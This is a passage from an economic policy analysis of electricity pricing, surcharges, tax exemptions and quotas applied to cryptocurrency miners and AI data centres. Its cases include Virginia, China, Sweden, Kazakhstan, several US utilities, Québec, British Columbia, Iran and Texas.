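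The tax exemption costs more as the boom grows, because a company that buys more chips avoids more tax. The head of Virginia's development agency defended the exemption by arguing that its cost had grown in proportion to the investment, Virginia Business reported.

Virginia's electricity use was flat from 2006 to 2020. JLARC's *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024) forecast that unconstrained demand would double within ten years, mainly because of data centres. According to VACo, the association of Virginia's counties, JLARC said legislators could extend the exemption, adjust it, or let it expire in 2035 to slow the industry's growth.

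In early 2026 some politicians wanted to act sooner. Virginia's Senate proposed a budget that would end the exemption in January 2027. The governor of Arizona called for repealing her state's exemption, and the governor of Illinois proposed pausing new ones for two years.

### China's western data centres

China is again trying to bring computing to its surplus power, this time through national planning. In 2022 it launched a programme called "East Data, West Computing", which designated eight regions as computing hubs. They include Inner Mongolia, Gansu, Ningxia and Guizhou, where power and land are cheap. Data centres there are meant to take work that can tolerate a delay, such as training models and storing records, while eastern sites handle tasks that need a fast response. Sichuan is part of another hub, so the programme covers two of the former mining regions, Inner Mongolia and Sichuan.

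Some local governments have added a discount that depends on the type of chip. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting power bills by up to half for large data centres that used Chinese chips, but not for those that used foreign ones. Chinese chips needed 30% to 50% more electricity than Nvidia's H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, to do the same work. At half price, a site using them would pay 25% to 35% less for power than one using H20s at full price.

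The subsidy removes one drawback of Chinese chips, but it is hard to tell how many sales it has produced. Regulators were also pressing companies to stop buying from Nvidia, and American export controls kept the best foreign chips out. A company with few other options would collect the subsidy for chips it had to buy anyway.

Chinese planners have found it easier to get data centres built in western China than to fill them. The national programme aimed to have at least 65% of rack space in use. In July 2025 Reuters reported that Chinese data centres were using only 20% to 30% of their capacity and that the government was planning a network to sell the surplus computing power. Local governments and inexperienced investors had built many sites before finding customers. Cheap power did little to help these sites, because owners still bear most of a chip's cost when it is idle.

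### How much the discounts attracted

Cheap power almost certainly attracted bitcoin miners, because they followed it from province to province within a single year. It probably also increased mining worldwide, since miners can buy more electricity with the same reward when power is cheaper.

The most detailed estimate for data centres comes from Sweden. Johansson and colleagues compared electricity use in the country's computing and information industries with the electricity tax rate, allowing for the industries' growth. In their main models, a 1% rise in the tax was associated with a 0.051% to 0.125% fall in electricity use. The 2017 reform cut the tax to 1/65 of its previous rate. If the same relationship held for a cut that large, it would have raised electricity use by a factor of between 65^0.051 and 65^0.125, or roughly 1.2 to 1.7. Between a fifth and two-fifths of the electricity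 used at the lower rate would then be due to the tax cut.

Sweden paid heavily for the extra demand. The tax discount was worth about 32 öre per kilowatt-hour. If a fifth of the use was new, then for each new kilowatt-hour the state gave up tax on four that would have been used anyway, or about 128 öre. If two-fifths was new, it gave up 48 öre per new kilowatt-hour. The annual average wholesale price of electricity ranged from 20 to 46 öre per kilowatt-hour between 2017 and 2020.

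These figures are uncertain because the models used at most 12 yearly observations, and the researchers warn that the correlation could be spurious. They also compared companies that had been granted the discount with companies that had been refused it. Those granted it used about 9,800 megawatt-hours more a year on average, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the two groups were not very alike. For example, no company with an American parent had been refused.

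JLARC reached a far higher figure for Virginia, estimating in 2019 that 90% of the investment by companies receiving the exemption would not have come to the state without it. The economist Timothy Bartik reviewed 30 studies of American business incentives in 2018 and found that incentives typically changed the decisions of only 2% to 25% of the companies that received them. Data centres may well be more responsive to incentives than most businesses, since they need few local workers or customers and many states offer similar exemptions. According to News-Press NOW, industry representatives unanimously told JLARC that losing the exemption would hurt Virginia, though they had an interest in saying so.

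Even if JLARC's 90% figure is right, it measures only Virginia's gain. Most of those data centres would presumably have gone to another state, and many of the competing states also offer exemptions. A state that repeals its exemption alone may lose projects to its neighbours. If all the states repealed their exemptions together, developers would have much less reason to move, and the states would collect the tax.

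## Surcharges and special tariffs

When a bitcoin mine opens, the local utility may have to buy extra power or build a substation. It can spread that cost over all its customers or recover it through a surcharge on the mine. Such a surcharge works if the mine pays it and stays. The same outcome is a failure when a government uses a surcharge to drive a user away, as China did with inefficient aluminium smelters.

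Recovering costs and deterring use call for different surcharges. A cost-recovery surcharge depends on what the user costs the grid. A deterrent surcharge has to exceed the gap between the user's power price and its break-even price, regardless of what the user costs others. For a modern mining machine running on power at five cents per kilowatt-hour in December 2026, that gap was just under one cent. For an AI data centre, where electricity is about 7% of yearly costs, the gap would be many times the power price.

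### Kazakhstan's sliding levy

Many cryptocurrency miners moved to Kazakhstan after China banned mining in 2021, and the country ran short of power that winter. A levy that was already planned took effect in January 2022, charging miners 1 tenge, about a fifth of a US cent, for each kilowatt-hour they used. It applied only to companies that did the mining themselves. PwC's *A tax on digital mining has been introduced in Kazakhstan* pointed out that many firms in the business only rented space and equipment to miners, so they owed nothing.

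In February 2022 President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev called the rate negligible and ordered an increase. But his digital development minister, Bagdat Musin, said Kazakhstan should stay attractive to miners and avoid a repeat of what had happened in China, according to The Tribune's *Kazakhstan plans big rise in taxes, electricity tariffs for bitcoin miners*. The economy minister, Alibek Kuantyrov, proposed a levy that would be higher for miners who paid less for power. He said it would even out the load and discourage miners from using domestic electricity, QazMonitor reported.

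Published accounts of the rates conflict, mainly because parliament changed the draft of June 2022. That draft had five brackets, from 10 tenge down to 1, according to Deloitte's *Overview of potential Tax Code changes that may affect your business* (2022). Orbitax's *Kazakhstan Changing Fee for Digital Mining of Cryptocurrencies* listed these draft brackets as approved. The law that Tokayev signed in July was much harsher. CoinDesk's *Kazakh Crypto Mining Tax Hike Signed Into Law by President Tokayev* (2022), which drew on the text of the amendments, gave a levy of 25 tenge for a miner whose power cost less than 1 tenge, falling to 1 tenge for a miner who paid more than 24. PwC's *Новый пакет изменений и дополнений в Налоговый кодекс* (2022), a summary of the signed law, gives the same range. The higher rates took effect in January 2023.

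Under the signed law, the power price and the levy added up to about 25 tenge per kilowatt-hour for almost everyone. A 10 MW mine that runs all year uses 87.6 million kilowatt-hours, so at 8 tenge per kilowatt-hour its power costs about 700 million tenge. In 2022 the levy added 88 million tenge. In 2023 the levy rate for that mine was about 17 tenge per kilowatt-hour, which came to roughly 1.5 billion tenge ($3.1 million at the 2022 exchange rate), or about twice the cost of its power.

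The table shows what three miners would have paid per kilowatt-hour, levy included, under each version of the rules.

| Miner's power price | 2022 levy | June 2022 draft | Law in force in 2023 | From 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 tenge | 9 | 18 | about 25 | 10 |
| 18 tenge | 19 | 23 | about 25 | 20 |
| 30 tenge | 31 | 31 | 31 | 32 |

An ordinary surcharge leaves miners with an incentive to seek cheap power. The 2023 levy removed it, because a miner who found electricity 5 tenge per kilowatt-hour cheaper paid about 5 tenge more in levy. In principle, this left the cheap power for households and factories. Electricity and levy together cost miners 25 tenge, then about five US cents, which CoinDesk described as roughly the most that miners were looking to pay in the United States and Canada. The levy in effect removed Kazakhstan's whole price advantage, but miners could still just afford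 to stay.

Under the law, miners with their own power plants paid a separate rate of 10 tenge, or 1 tenge if the plant was renewable. A miner whose meter was missing or broken paid the full 25 tenge, which made it expensive to hide consumption.

The sliding levy lasted one year. A December 2023 law replaced it with a flat 2 tenge, or 1 tenge for power generated off the national grid, according to Chambers' *Changes to the Tax Code of the Republic of Kazakhstan in 2024*. For the 10 MW mine in the example, the yearly levy fell from about 1.5 billion tenge to 175 million. The general rate was still 2 tenge in 2026, and miners with a missing or faulty meter owed 25 tenge, according to Unicase's *Taxation of Mining and Cryptocurrency* (2026).

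### What happened to licensed mining

Licensed miners produced about 7,200 bitcoins from 2023 to May 2026, according to Valiyeva's *Kazakhstan Collected 35 Billion Tenge From Legal Crypto Miners*. She gives 3,400 for 2024, 2,300 for 2025 and 519.5 for the first five months of 2026, which leaves roughly 1,000 for 2023, the year of the sliding levy.

Those counts need adjusting because bitcoin's rules halved the number of new coins in April 2024. Kazakhstan's licensed miners earned about 0.3% of all new bitcoins worldwide in 2023, 1.6% in 2024, 1.4% in 2025 and 0.8% in early 2026. According to The Tribune, the country hosted a fifth of the world's cryptocurrency mining, licensed or not, in early 2022.

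Changes other than the sliding levy and its repeal may also explain the low output of 2023 and the recovery that followed. Licensing was new in 2023, so many companies were only starting to appear in the official figures. Bitcoin's price more than doubled during 2024. Most of the decline from a fifth of world mining probably came before the sliding levy existed. The grid operator had cut miners off in January 2022, and by March the authorities had closed 106 mines and seized 67,000 machines. Output fell again in 2025 and 2026 while the levy stayed at 2 tenge.

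The levy didn't raise much money either. Licensed miners paid about 35 billion tenge in taxes of all kinds over almost three and a half years. Most of that was value-added tax on imported machines, so the levy brought in less than 17.5 billion tenge, perhaps $35 million.

Since August 2026 miners have been able to apply for a different arrangement, in which they buy electricity directly from power producers at regulated ceiling prices and give the state 10% of the coins they mine, after deducting the cost of the electricity. Kazakhstan has thus gone from discouraging miners from using its cheap power to taking a share of what they earn with it. The 10% charge affects behaviour much less than a levy on consumption. If a machine earns six cents per kilowatt-hour on five-cent power, it has one cent left, and the state takes a tenth of a cent. If it earns less than its power costs, the state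 takes nothing. So the charge alone can never make it worthwhile to switch off a machine that covers its power bill.

### Small utilities with cheap hydropower

The public utilities of Chelan and Grant counties in Washington State own large dams on the Columbia River. In the late 2010s they charged local customers around two to three cents per kilowatt-hour, among the lowest prices in the country. They sell their surplus power on the wholesale market, and the income helps keep local rates down.

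A miner who moves in and pays the local rate takes some of that surplus. Suppose a utility can sell power on the wholesale market for five cents a kilowatt-hour and a 10 MW mine pays three. The utility loses two cents on each kilowatt-hour, or about $1.75 million a year, and other residents must make up the difference. If the utility charges the mine five cents, nobody else is worse off. The mine may well close at that price, but only because it depended on a discount that its neighbours paid for.

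When bitcoin's price soared in 2017, Grant County's utility received requests for more than twice as much power as all its existing customers used. In August 2018 it created a rate class for "evolving industries", meaning those with an uncertain future that could take up a large share of its load. The new rates began in April 2019 and rose in steps over three years. Chelan's commissioners approved a separate mining rate in December 2018, tied to the market price of power instead of the cost of running the dams.

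Miners in Grant County sued, arguing that the utility had unlawfully singled them out. A federal district court ruled for the utility in 2020, and an appeals court upheld the ruling in 2021. This could give other utilities some confidence. The utility had based its rate on the financial risk the new customers posed, which is easier to defend in court than a dislike of cryptocurrency.

The effect of the rates on mining is hard to isolate because bitcoin fell from almost $20,000 in December 2017 to below $4,000 a year later. Giga Watt, a company that housed machines for miners across central Washington, filed for bankruptcy in November 2018, several months before Grant County's higher rates began. For a miner, an 80% fall in the coin price is equivalent to a fivefold increase in the price of power, which is far larger than any increase utility commissions were proposing.

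The municipal utility in Plattsburgh, a small city in northern New York, was entitled to about 104 MW of cheap hydropower and had to buy anything beyond that at market prices. Industrial customers paid about two cents per kilowatt-hour and households about four and a half. In the cold January of 2018, with cryptocurrency miners using around a tenth of the city's power, demand exceeded the allocation and household bills jumped.

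Suppose, for example, that the city needs 114 MW in a cold month, of which miners use 10 MW. The first 104 MW cost 2 cents per kilowatt-hour, and the utility has to buy the other 10 MW on the market at 10 cents. If it averages the cost over all customers, everyone's supply cost rises to 2.7 cents, an increase of 35%. If it assigns the market power to the miners, they pay 10 cents and everyone else still pays 2.

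In March 2018 New York's utility regulator allowed municipal utilities to do roughly that for customers who drew more than 300 kW and used more than 250 kilowatt-hours a year per square foot of floor space. The second threshold covers a warehouse full of computers whether or not they mine bitcoin, so an AI data centre would meet it as well.

Plattsburgh also stopped approving new mines for up to 18 months, though it lifted the freeze early in 2019. The city protected its households, but its largest miner, Coinmint, kept its existing site and turned to Massena, less than 100 miles west in the same state, for its main expansion. Coinmint took over part of a former aluminium smelter there, with a grid connection several times larger than Plattsburgh's entire hydropower allocation.

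### What mining cost the neighbours

In *When Cryptomining Comes to Town*, the finance economists Matteo Benetton, Giovanni Compiani and Adair Morse tried to measure the harm across upstate New York. They used changes in the bitcoin price, because miners choose towns where power is cheap, which would skew a simple comparison of towns with and without mines. When the bitcoin price rises, miners use more electricity for reasons unrelated to the local economy, so they are more likely to have caused any increase in local power prices that follows.

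They then estimated how much electricity households and small businesses buy at different prices, and calculated what their bills would have been without the miners. The 2021 version of the paper put the extra cost to the two groups at about $244 million a year, and a later version raised it to $296 million. A 2022 White House report on cryptocurrency and energy expressed the earlier estimate as about $82 a year per household and $164 per small business.

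The method has a weakness in this period because Bitcoin's price peaked in December 2017, shortly before a severe cold spell pushed up power prices across the north-eastern United States. Any estimate of mining's effect has to separate it from the effect of the weather, and with only a few years of data, the result can depend a good deal on how that is done. The change between versions of the paper is another reason for some caution about the exact figure.

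When a large new customer joins the grid, more expensive power plants have to run, and in a wholesale market the most expensive plant needed sets the price for everyone. The miners in the study paid their own electricity bills, but their neighbours' bills still rose. A surcharge that covers only the power and wires serving the mine would not recover that increase.

In China, where the government fixed electricity prices, the economists found that mining made power scarcer rather than more expensive, and that wages and investment fell in cities that miners had entered.

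### The American excise tax that never passed

In March 2023 the Biden administration proposed a federal tax on the electricity that cryptocurrency miners use. It would have started at 10% of the cost of the power and reached 30% in its third year. Miners who generated their own electricity would have paid the tax on its estimated value, whereas they can avoid most surcharges by generating power on site.

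The White House's Council of Economic Advisers defended the tax as a way to make miners pay for costs they imposed on others, including pollution and higher electricity prices. It expected the tax to raise $3.5 billion over ten years, an average of $350 million a year. At the full rate, miners would have spent a little under $1.2 billion a year on taxed electricity to produce that revenue.

A percentage tax works in almost the opposite way to Kazakhstan's sliding levy. At 30%, a miner paying three cents per kilowatt-hour would have owed 0.9 cents in tax, and one paying six cents would have owed 1.8 cents. The tax would have widened the price advantage of the cheapest sites and pushed miners towards them.

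The 30% tax would also have hit a bitcoin mine far harder than an AI data centre. At five cents per kilowatt-hour, it adds one and a half cents. At bitcoin's price in early December 2026, that would shut down even the efficient S21 XP. In Epoch AI's model of a 1 GW data centre, the same tax would cost about $177 million a year, or 2% of the total annual cost.

Congress never came close to passing the proposal. Republicans controlled the House of Representatives and opposed new taxes in general and this one in particular. Negotiators left it out of the May 2023 agreement to raise the federal debt limit, and Warren Davidson, a Republican congressman, counted blocking it among his party's victories. Biden proposed it again in March 2024, but Congress again did not pass it.

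Opponents also had a decent argument against the tax's design. It applied at the same rate to coal and wind power, so it was a poor way to reduce pollution. It also covered only electricity used for mining, so a steelworks or an ordinary data centre drawing as much power from the same grid would have paid nothing. Miners could also have moved to countries with dirtier power. Supporters could reply that lower bills for American households were worth having even if miners moved abroad, but that is an argument for protecting the local grid, which states and utilities already had simpler ways to do.

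### Tariffs for very large customers

A utility may spend years and hundreds of millions of dollars on lines and substations for a data centre that is then built smaller than planned, or not at all. The utility's other customers are left paying for the equipment. This financial risk has little to do with the price of each kilowatt-hour.

American utilities have responded with special tariffs for large loads. These require a long contract and a minimum payment each month, whether or not the customer uses the power. Customers with weak finances usually have to put up a deposit or another form of security. Three of the main examples look like this:

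| Utility | Size of customer | Length of contract | Minimum payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEP Ohio | New data centres above 25 MW | Up to 12 years, including a four-year build-up | 85% of contracted demand |
| Indiana Michigan Power | 70 MW or more at one site | 12 years, after a build-up of up to five years | 80% of contracted demand |
| Dominion Energy Virginia, from 2027 | 25 MW or more | 14 years, including a build-up | 85% of contracted demand for wires, 60% for generation |

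Data centre load at AEP Ohio, which serves the area around Columbus, grew from about 100 MW in 2020 to 600 MW in 2024, and contracts the utility had already signed would bring that to around 5,000 MW by 2030. In March 2023 it stopped signing new agreements with data centres in central Ohio because its transmission lines could not carry the power they requested. By the time it proposed the tariff in May 2024, it had requests for more than 30,000 MW.

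Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft objected that the plan treated data centres differently from other large customers, and they offered an alternative. Ohio's regulator sided with the utility in July 2025. New data centre customers must now show that they can afford their commitments, and they owe an exit fee if they abandon the project.

Suppose the charges covered by the minimum come to $10 per kilowatt of demand each month. A developer that reserves 100 MW and never builds owes for 85 MW, or $10.2 million a year, until it pays an exit fee. That could ruin a small firm with an option on land but no tenant. A company that fills a site with AI chips would pay most of that money anyway. Even counted entirely as an extra cost, the $10.2 million would add about 1% to the roughly $850 million a year that it costs to own and run 100 MW of AI computing.

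AEP Ohio's queue fell from about 30,000 MW to 13,000 MW within a few months of the decision, once developers had to commit money to the load they requested.

### How much of the Ohio queue was real

Developers can't have planned to build everything in the old queue. Epoch AI estimates that running every AI chip in the world at the end of 2025 would have taken 30 GW, and this queue was about that large for one utility in one state. Requests had cost developers very little, so a company that wanted a single 500 MW site could ask four utilities for power, or ask the same utility about four plots of land, and build wherever it got an answer first. Dropping the other three requests would shrink the queues by 1,500 MW without reducing the number of data centres built.

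The 17,000 MW wasn't necessarily all speculative, and AEP Ohio's totals don't distinguish projects that moved from projects that never existed. Some developers had waited more than two years under the utility's freeze and may have found power in another state. Others may have had sound projects but no tenant willing to commit for 12 years. A cloud firm with thin margins and expensive debt would find it much harder than Google to provide security, so the tariff may have favoured the largest companies without reducing the amount of computing by much.

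The 13,000 MW that remained is also more than 20 times the data centre load that the utility was serving in 2024, and many of those projects may never open either. A queue is therefore a bad measure of a policy's effect on AI, and megawatts under construction would be a much better one. On the available evidence, the Ohio tariff mainly removed weak requests. This may even have sped up the serious projects, since the utility's engineers could stop planning for customers who were never going to come.

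### The White House pledge

In February 2026, several large technology companies prepared to sign a White House pledge to keep the cost of their data centres' power off household bills. The pledge sets no price, and no regulator enforces it. State commissions still decide how each utility divides its costs, and a company would keep the pledge mostly by accepting tariffs like Ohio's or by paying for new power plants. Axios noted that the pledge could prove more expensive than it looked if continued shortages raised power prices until they took a larger share of the companies' costs.

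Much also depends on what counts as paying for one's own power. A data centre can pay its entire bill and the cost of its own substation and still raise the wholesale price for everyone else on the grid, as the miners did in upstate New York. To prevent this, the companies would have to add new generation about as fast as their demand grows, or use less when power is short.

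## Rationing and quotas

An AI company can absorb almost any electricity surcharge, but it can't pay to exceed a limit on quantity. Suppose a site uses 100 MW and the grid operator cuts it to 50. AI computing has to bring in about $1.20 per kilowatt-hour to cover its costs, so the company would pay ten times the usual tariff for the lost power, but nobody will sell it. Most utilities charge fixed tariffs, so the company can't outbid households on the same grid, and a full transmission line can't carry more at any price. Unless the company generates its own electricity, it has to switch machines off.

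### How an operator cuts off a customer

Grid operators forecast demand a day or more ahead and compare it with what power plants can produce. If they expect a shortfall, they call on reserve plants and buy from neighbouring grids. If that isn't enough, they reduce the supply scheduled for particular customers. A big cryptocurrency mine usually has its own substation, so the utility can disconnect it if the owner ignores an order to cut its use. A mine hidden in an apartment block shares a line with its neighbours, and inspectors have to find it before the utility can disconnect it.

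When a power system breaks down suddenly, there is no time to issue orders, so automatic equipment disconnects whole districts within seconds, regardless of how customers there are using the electricity.

Some customers agree in advance to cut their electricity use on request. Under the terms in Hydro-Québec's *Modifications proposées au tarif pour usage cryptographique appliqué aux chaînes de blocs* (2026), a filing by Québec's state-owned utility, a cryptocurrency mine must reduce its power draw on two hours' notice to 5% of its peak over the previous 12 months, for up to 300 hours a year. The mine's operator pays one Canadian dollar, about 70 US cents, for each kilowatt-hour above that limit.

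No miner would pay the penalty to earn six cents per kilowatt-hour, but an AI data centre probably would. Running a 100 MW site at full load through all 300 hours when the penalty applies would cost about C$28.5 million (US$20 million) in penalties, a little over 2% of the site's annual cost. The penalty is in effect a quantity limit for miners, but it would be only a modest surcharge for an AI company unless the utility was also willing to disconnect the site.

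### Sharing out a quota

A government that sets a quota also has to decide who gets the power. An auction gives it to the highest bidder. In 2018, Hydro-Québec first proposed something close to an auction for a 500 MW block reserved for blockchain companies. Bidders would have offered at least one cent per kilowatt-hour above the normal price, and the utility would have judged them on jobs and investment as well. AI companies would easily outbid miners in any auction open to both.

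A queue serves applicants in the order they apply. It rewards companies for applying early, even for doubtful projects, as AEP Ohio's did.

Under a licensing system, officials can favour companies that create jobs or build where the grid has room. But when power is worth far more than it costs, applicants also have a reason to pay bribes. *The Geopolitics behind the Cryptocurrency Mining in Kazakhstan* (Estecahandy, 2023) describes a mine near the city of Taraz whose backers allegedly paid electricity company employees up to 1.5 million tenge, about $3,000. The mine was getting a preferential rate for power that was officially for making clothes.

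### Kazakhstan's welcome and the shortage of 2021

Kazakhstan legalised cryptocurrency mining in 2020 and hoped to profit from it. Digital development minister Bagdat Musin said that 13 mines had already opened, with investments of 80 billion tenge ($188 million), and that total investment would reach 500 billion tenge by 2025, according to IntelliNews.

After China banned cryptocurrency mining in 2021, far more machines arrived in Kazakhstan than anyone had planned for. During three months of fieldwork there in 2023, Estecahandy interviewed the head of sales at a large mining company, who said he had been getting dozens of calls a day from China, although his company had only just built a 180 MW mine.

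Kazakhstan's surplus power was in the north, near the big coal plants, and the lines to the south were too weak to carry much of it. Large mines were mostly in the north. Many smaller ones were in the south, where the winters are milder, and some were in people's homes. A student told Estecahandy about a party in a three-bedroom flat in Almaty where two of the rooms were full of working mining machines. Over the first ten months of 2021, electricity use rose 11.6% in the south and 5.7% in the north.

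Rolling blackouts began in July. At the end of September the energy minister, Magzum Mirzagaliyev, proposed limiting each mine to 1 MW and the whole industry to 100 MW. Registered miners alone were using over 600 MW by the end of the year, so the national cap would have shut down at least five-sixths of their load. The limit per mine would have left the 180 MW mine with less than 1% of its power while sparing small mines, which are harder to inspect. The miners' association objected that the government should go after unregistered mines instead of companies that paid taxes.

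On 15 October, after three major coal plants had shut down, the grid operator, KEGOC, started rationing electricity to its biggest customers. A local consultant quoted in The Block's *Following energy shortage, Kazakhstan is reining in 2021's stampede of crypto miners* (2022) said all the large mining centres were off for about a month. They were switching back on in early January when Mirzagaliyev promised nobody was planning to cut off registered miners.

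The promise lasted less than three weeks. KEGOC cancelled all planned supply to miners from 24 to 31 January, according to a 21 January memo quoted in CoinDesk's *Kazakh Crypto Miners Cut Off From Electricity Supply Until End of January* (2022). The miners' association said the power had already stopped on 17 January and that the shutdown was costing its members about $1 million a day, according to Neftegaz.RU's *Kazakhstan power operator cuts crypto miners off the grid*. Digital Money Box's *Kazakhstan Extends Power Cuts for Cryptocurrency Miners* reported that KEGOC later extended the cut-off to 7 February.

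Registered mines were the easiest to switch off because the authorities knew where they were. One owner of small mines in the south told Estecahandy that she had declared them in 2021 to pay the required taxes. Soon afterwards, police and utility staff came and told her to stop mining. One officer laughed and said they had found her because of her declaration. She knew of undeclared mines that kept running.

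Over five days in February 2022, police found 202 MW of hidden mining capacity, 128 MW of it in the southern region of Turkestan, according to QazaqGreen's *Mining Gambit* (2022).

### How far miners were to blame

A blackout hit southern Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan and Kyrgyzstan on 25 January 2022. KEGOC had cut off the miners by 24 January at the latest, and it explicitly did not attribute the blackout to them. KEGOC's *Regarding the causes of power outages in the southern regions of Kazakhstan* (2022) traces the blackout to a short circuit at a power plant in Uzbekistan, which lost more than 1,500 MW of generation. Uzbekistan then drew the missing power from Kazakhstan and overloaded the lines running south.

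Miners probably contributed a good deal to the shortage of the preceding months. Kazakhstan used about 107 TWh of electricity in 2020. KEGOC says consumption grew by more than 6% in 2021, compared with about 2% in each of the two years before. The extra four percentage points come to about 4.3 TWh. By Mirzagaliyev's count, registered miners used 600 MW and unregistered ones 340 MW. At that rate, they would have used 4.1 TWh in half a year, or nearly all the extra growth. This is only a rough check, since some mines dated from 2017 and other industries were recovering from the pandemic.

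KEGOC listed the high rate of power plant faults first among the causes of the shortage, ahead of rising demand. The grid might have had about 900 MW to spare when the coal plants failed if the miners had not been using it, but more reliable plants might have let it supply the miners as well, at least in the north.

Low electricity prices may have contributed to both problems by attracting miners and leaving plant owners with less money for maintenance. In late 2022, after the authorities had closed many of the mines, a plant in the northern city of Ekibastuz broke down and left residents without heating at −30°C. Its owner said price caps had kept him from maintaining it properly, though he had an obvious interest in saying so.

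### Who left, and the quota law of 2023

On 24 November 2021, 40 days after rationing began, the mining company Xive said it was closing its mine in southern Kazakhstan (McGregor, 2021, *Kazakhstan welcomed the Bitcoin miners that China banned*). Xive's co-founder said other miners were moving to Russia and the United States. By early January 2022 BitFuFu, one of the largest mining companies, had abandoned its machines in Kazakhstan in favour of its American operations.

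These dates show how soon companies decided to leave, not how long they took to relocate. BitFuFu left its machines behind, so it needed new ones to replace that capacity. Not every company wanted to leave. The Chinese manufacturer Canaan announced on 4 January 2022, less than three weeks before KEGOC ordered the complete cut-off, that it was adding 10,000 machines in Kazakhstan.

Kazakhstan's new digital asset law took effect in April 2023. Miners need a three-year licence, according to JURIST's *How Kazakhstan's New Digital Asset Law Could Pave the Way*. They may buy electricity only within quotas approved by the energy ministry and only from listed sources, such as renewable plants, imports and their own generators, according to KPMG (2023). They also have to install automatic meters. CoinGeek reported that miners could use the national grid only when it had surplus power, which licensed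 miners would bid for.

The rules make hidden consumption easier to detect and keep miners off the grid when others need the power. They also make mining more expensive, because a machine limited to surplus hours earns nothing the rest of the time. Estecahandy expected only the largest companies to survive. In July 2022, fewer than half of the 330 mining companies on the government's register were operating. Estecahandy also pointed out that imported power would have to come mainly from Russia, which could cut off the supply.

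The quotas' effect on licensed mining is hard to separate from that of the sliding levy, which took effect the same year.

### Québec's unfilled block

In 2018, blockchain companies requested more power than Hydro-Québec could supply in the short and medium term. The provincial government temporarily stopped the utility from processing their requests and asked the energy regulator for special rules.

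The regulator settled on a new block of 300 MW. Existing customers kept 158 MW from Hydro-Québec and 210 MW from municipal utilities, so the industry had up to 668 MW in all, according to Hydro-Québec's *The Régie de l'énergie hands down its decision in the blockchain file* (2019). The regulator also dropped the price bids. Jobs, payroll and investment per megawatt each counted for 30% of an applicant's score, and reuse of waste heat counted for 10%.

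The utility took bids until the end of October 2019. Only five customers received power, according to Hydro-Québec's *Demande d'accès à l'information DAI-2025-0601* (2026), and their projects totalled 32.6 MW, or 11% of the block.

The size of the quota therefore can't have held miners back. Bitcoin was worth about half as much in October 2019 as at its 2017 peak, so some of the earlier demand had probably gone. The scoring also didn't suit mines, which employ very few people per megawatt. Winning bidders also had to accept the 300 hours of cuts, though those cost little compared with a fall in bitcoin's price.

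In November 2022 Hydro-Québec asked the regulator to suspend allocation of the remaining 270 MW or so of the mining quota because the province's spare power was shrinking, CoinDesk (2022) reported. Any mining project of 50 kW or more now needs the Québec government's authorisation. Hydro-Québec has also asked to raise miners' price to about 19.5 Canadian cents per kilowatt-hour, The Canadian Press (2026) reported. That is more than twice what an efficient machine earned per kilowatt-hour in December 2026, so the size of the quota would hardly matter at that price.

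### British Columbia and the company that switched to AI

In 2021, British Columbia's utility, BC Hydro, expected to have surplus electricity for about ten years. Cryptocurrency miners then requested a total of 16 million megawatt-hours a year, as much as 1.5 million homes use. BC Hydro had 2 million residential customers.

In December 2022 British Columbia's cabinet froze new grid connections for cryptocurrency mining for 18 months. Conifex, a forestry company, lost its place in the queue for two 150 MW sites and sued. The sites would have used about 2.5 million megawatt-hours a year, nearly half the output of the province's new Site C dam, according to The Energy Mag's *British Columbia Court Upholds Bitcoin Mining Power Limits* (2025).

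Conifex argued that a utility has to serve all its customers without "undue discrimination". The first judge ruled that a utility can treat customers differently if they use electricity differently, and that cryptocurrency mines do, because they draw huge amounts almost around the clock. He also said that a complete moratorium would need new legislation. In May 2024 the province passed a law giving the cabinet explicit powers over miners' electricity, and the cabinet extended the suspension to December 2025. The Court of Appeal for British Columbia upheld the judge's decision in *Conifex Timber Inc. v. British Columbia (Lieutenant Governor in Council)* (2025).

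In May 2024 Conifex told BC Hydro that the two sites would serve AI companies instead of mining cryptocurrency. It wanted the same connections and amount of power, and said its requests should go ahead without further delay. BC Hydro disputed that the requests could simply return to the queue, and the appeal court left that question to the utilities regulator. A rule that applies only to mining gives a developer a reason to find another use for the power.

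British Columbia's *Energy Statutes Amendment Act, 2025* has since extended the province's controls to AI, letting the cabinet prohibit, cap or auction electricity for cryptocurrency mining, data processing and AI. The act contains no figures, but The Deep Dive's *British Columbia Caps Power for AI Data Centers, Bans Crypto Mining* reported that the government planned to offer 300 MW to AI companies and 100 MW to other data centres every two years through bidding, and none to new cryptocurrency mines. Bloomberg Government's *Canadian Province Moves to Limit AI Power Use, Ban Crypto Mining* (2025) reported that the energy ministry said it was giving priority to users such as mineral mines and natural gas plants because they provide more jobs and revenue.

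The AI quota would be too small for a campus like Microsoft's Fairwater, which will probably need more than seven times as much power by 2028.

### Iran's seasonal shutdowns

Iran legalised mining in 2019 but required licensed miners to sell their coins to the central bank and pay much more for electricity than ordinary customers.

During a wave of blackouts in May 2021, Iranian President Hassan Rouhani banned all cryptocurrency mining until 22 September. He said about 85% of it was unlicensed. The government ordered another shutdown that winter, and in June 2022 it again cut off power to the 118 licensed mining operations before the summer peak in demand.

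A miner who obeyed Iran's 2021 shutdown order lost nearly four months, or about a third of the year's output. An unlicensed miner could keep running on much cheaper, subsidised electricity meant for households or factories, so each shutdown made a licence less valuable. In 2025 the head of Tehran's electricity distribution company said that more than 95% of the country's 427,000 mining machines were unlicensed. Counts of hidden machines are partly guesswork, but the policy very likely pushed miners to operate without licences.

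Iran's share of world bitcoin mining fell from about 4.5% in 2021 to 3.1% in 2024, but the network's total computing power more than doubled over the same period. If those estimates are right, miners in Iran were doing more computing in 2024 than in 2021.

### Texas pays miners to switch off

Texas has mostly relied on financial incentives to get miners to cut their power use. Large miners there often buy power years ahead at a fixed price. When the market price rises above what their machines earn, they can switch off and sell the power back. The grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), also pays some large customers to stand ready to cut their use. The state bases much of a large user's transmission charge on its draw during the highest peak of each summer month, so a mine that is off then has a lower charge the following year.

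The wholesale price can reach $5 per kilowatt-hour. At that price, a 100 MW mine could sell an hour's power for $500,000, whereas mining that earned six cents per kilowatt-hour would bring in $6,000. In August 2023 the mining company Riot Platforms received $31.7 million in power credits and payments for reducing demand, over three times the value of the 333 bitcoins it mined that month. It had mined 410 in July.

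These payments reduce mining on the hottest afternoons, but they can increase it over the whole year because they make Texas mines more profitable, which encourages companies to build more. Ratepayers may still get good value if the alternative is paying for a power plant that runs for a few dozen hours a year.

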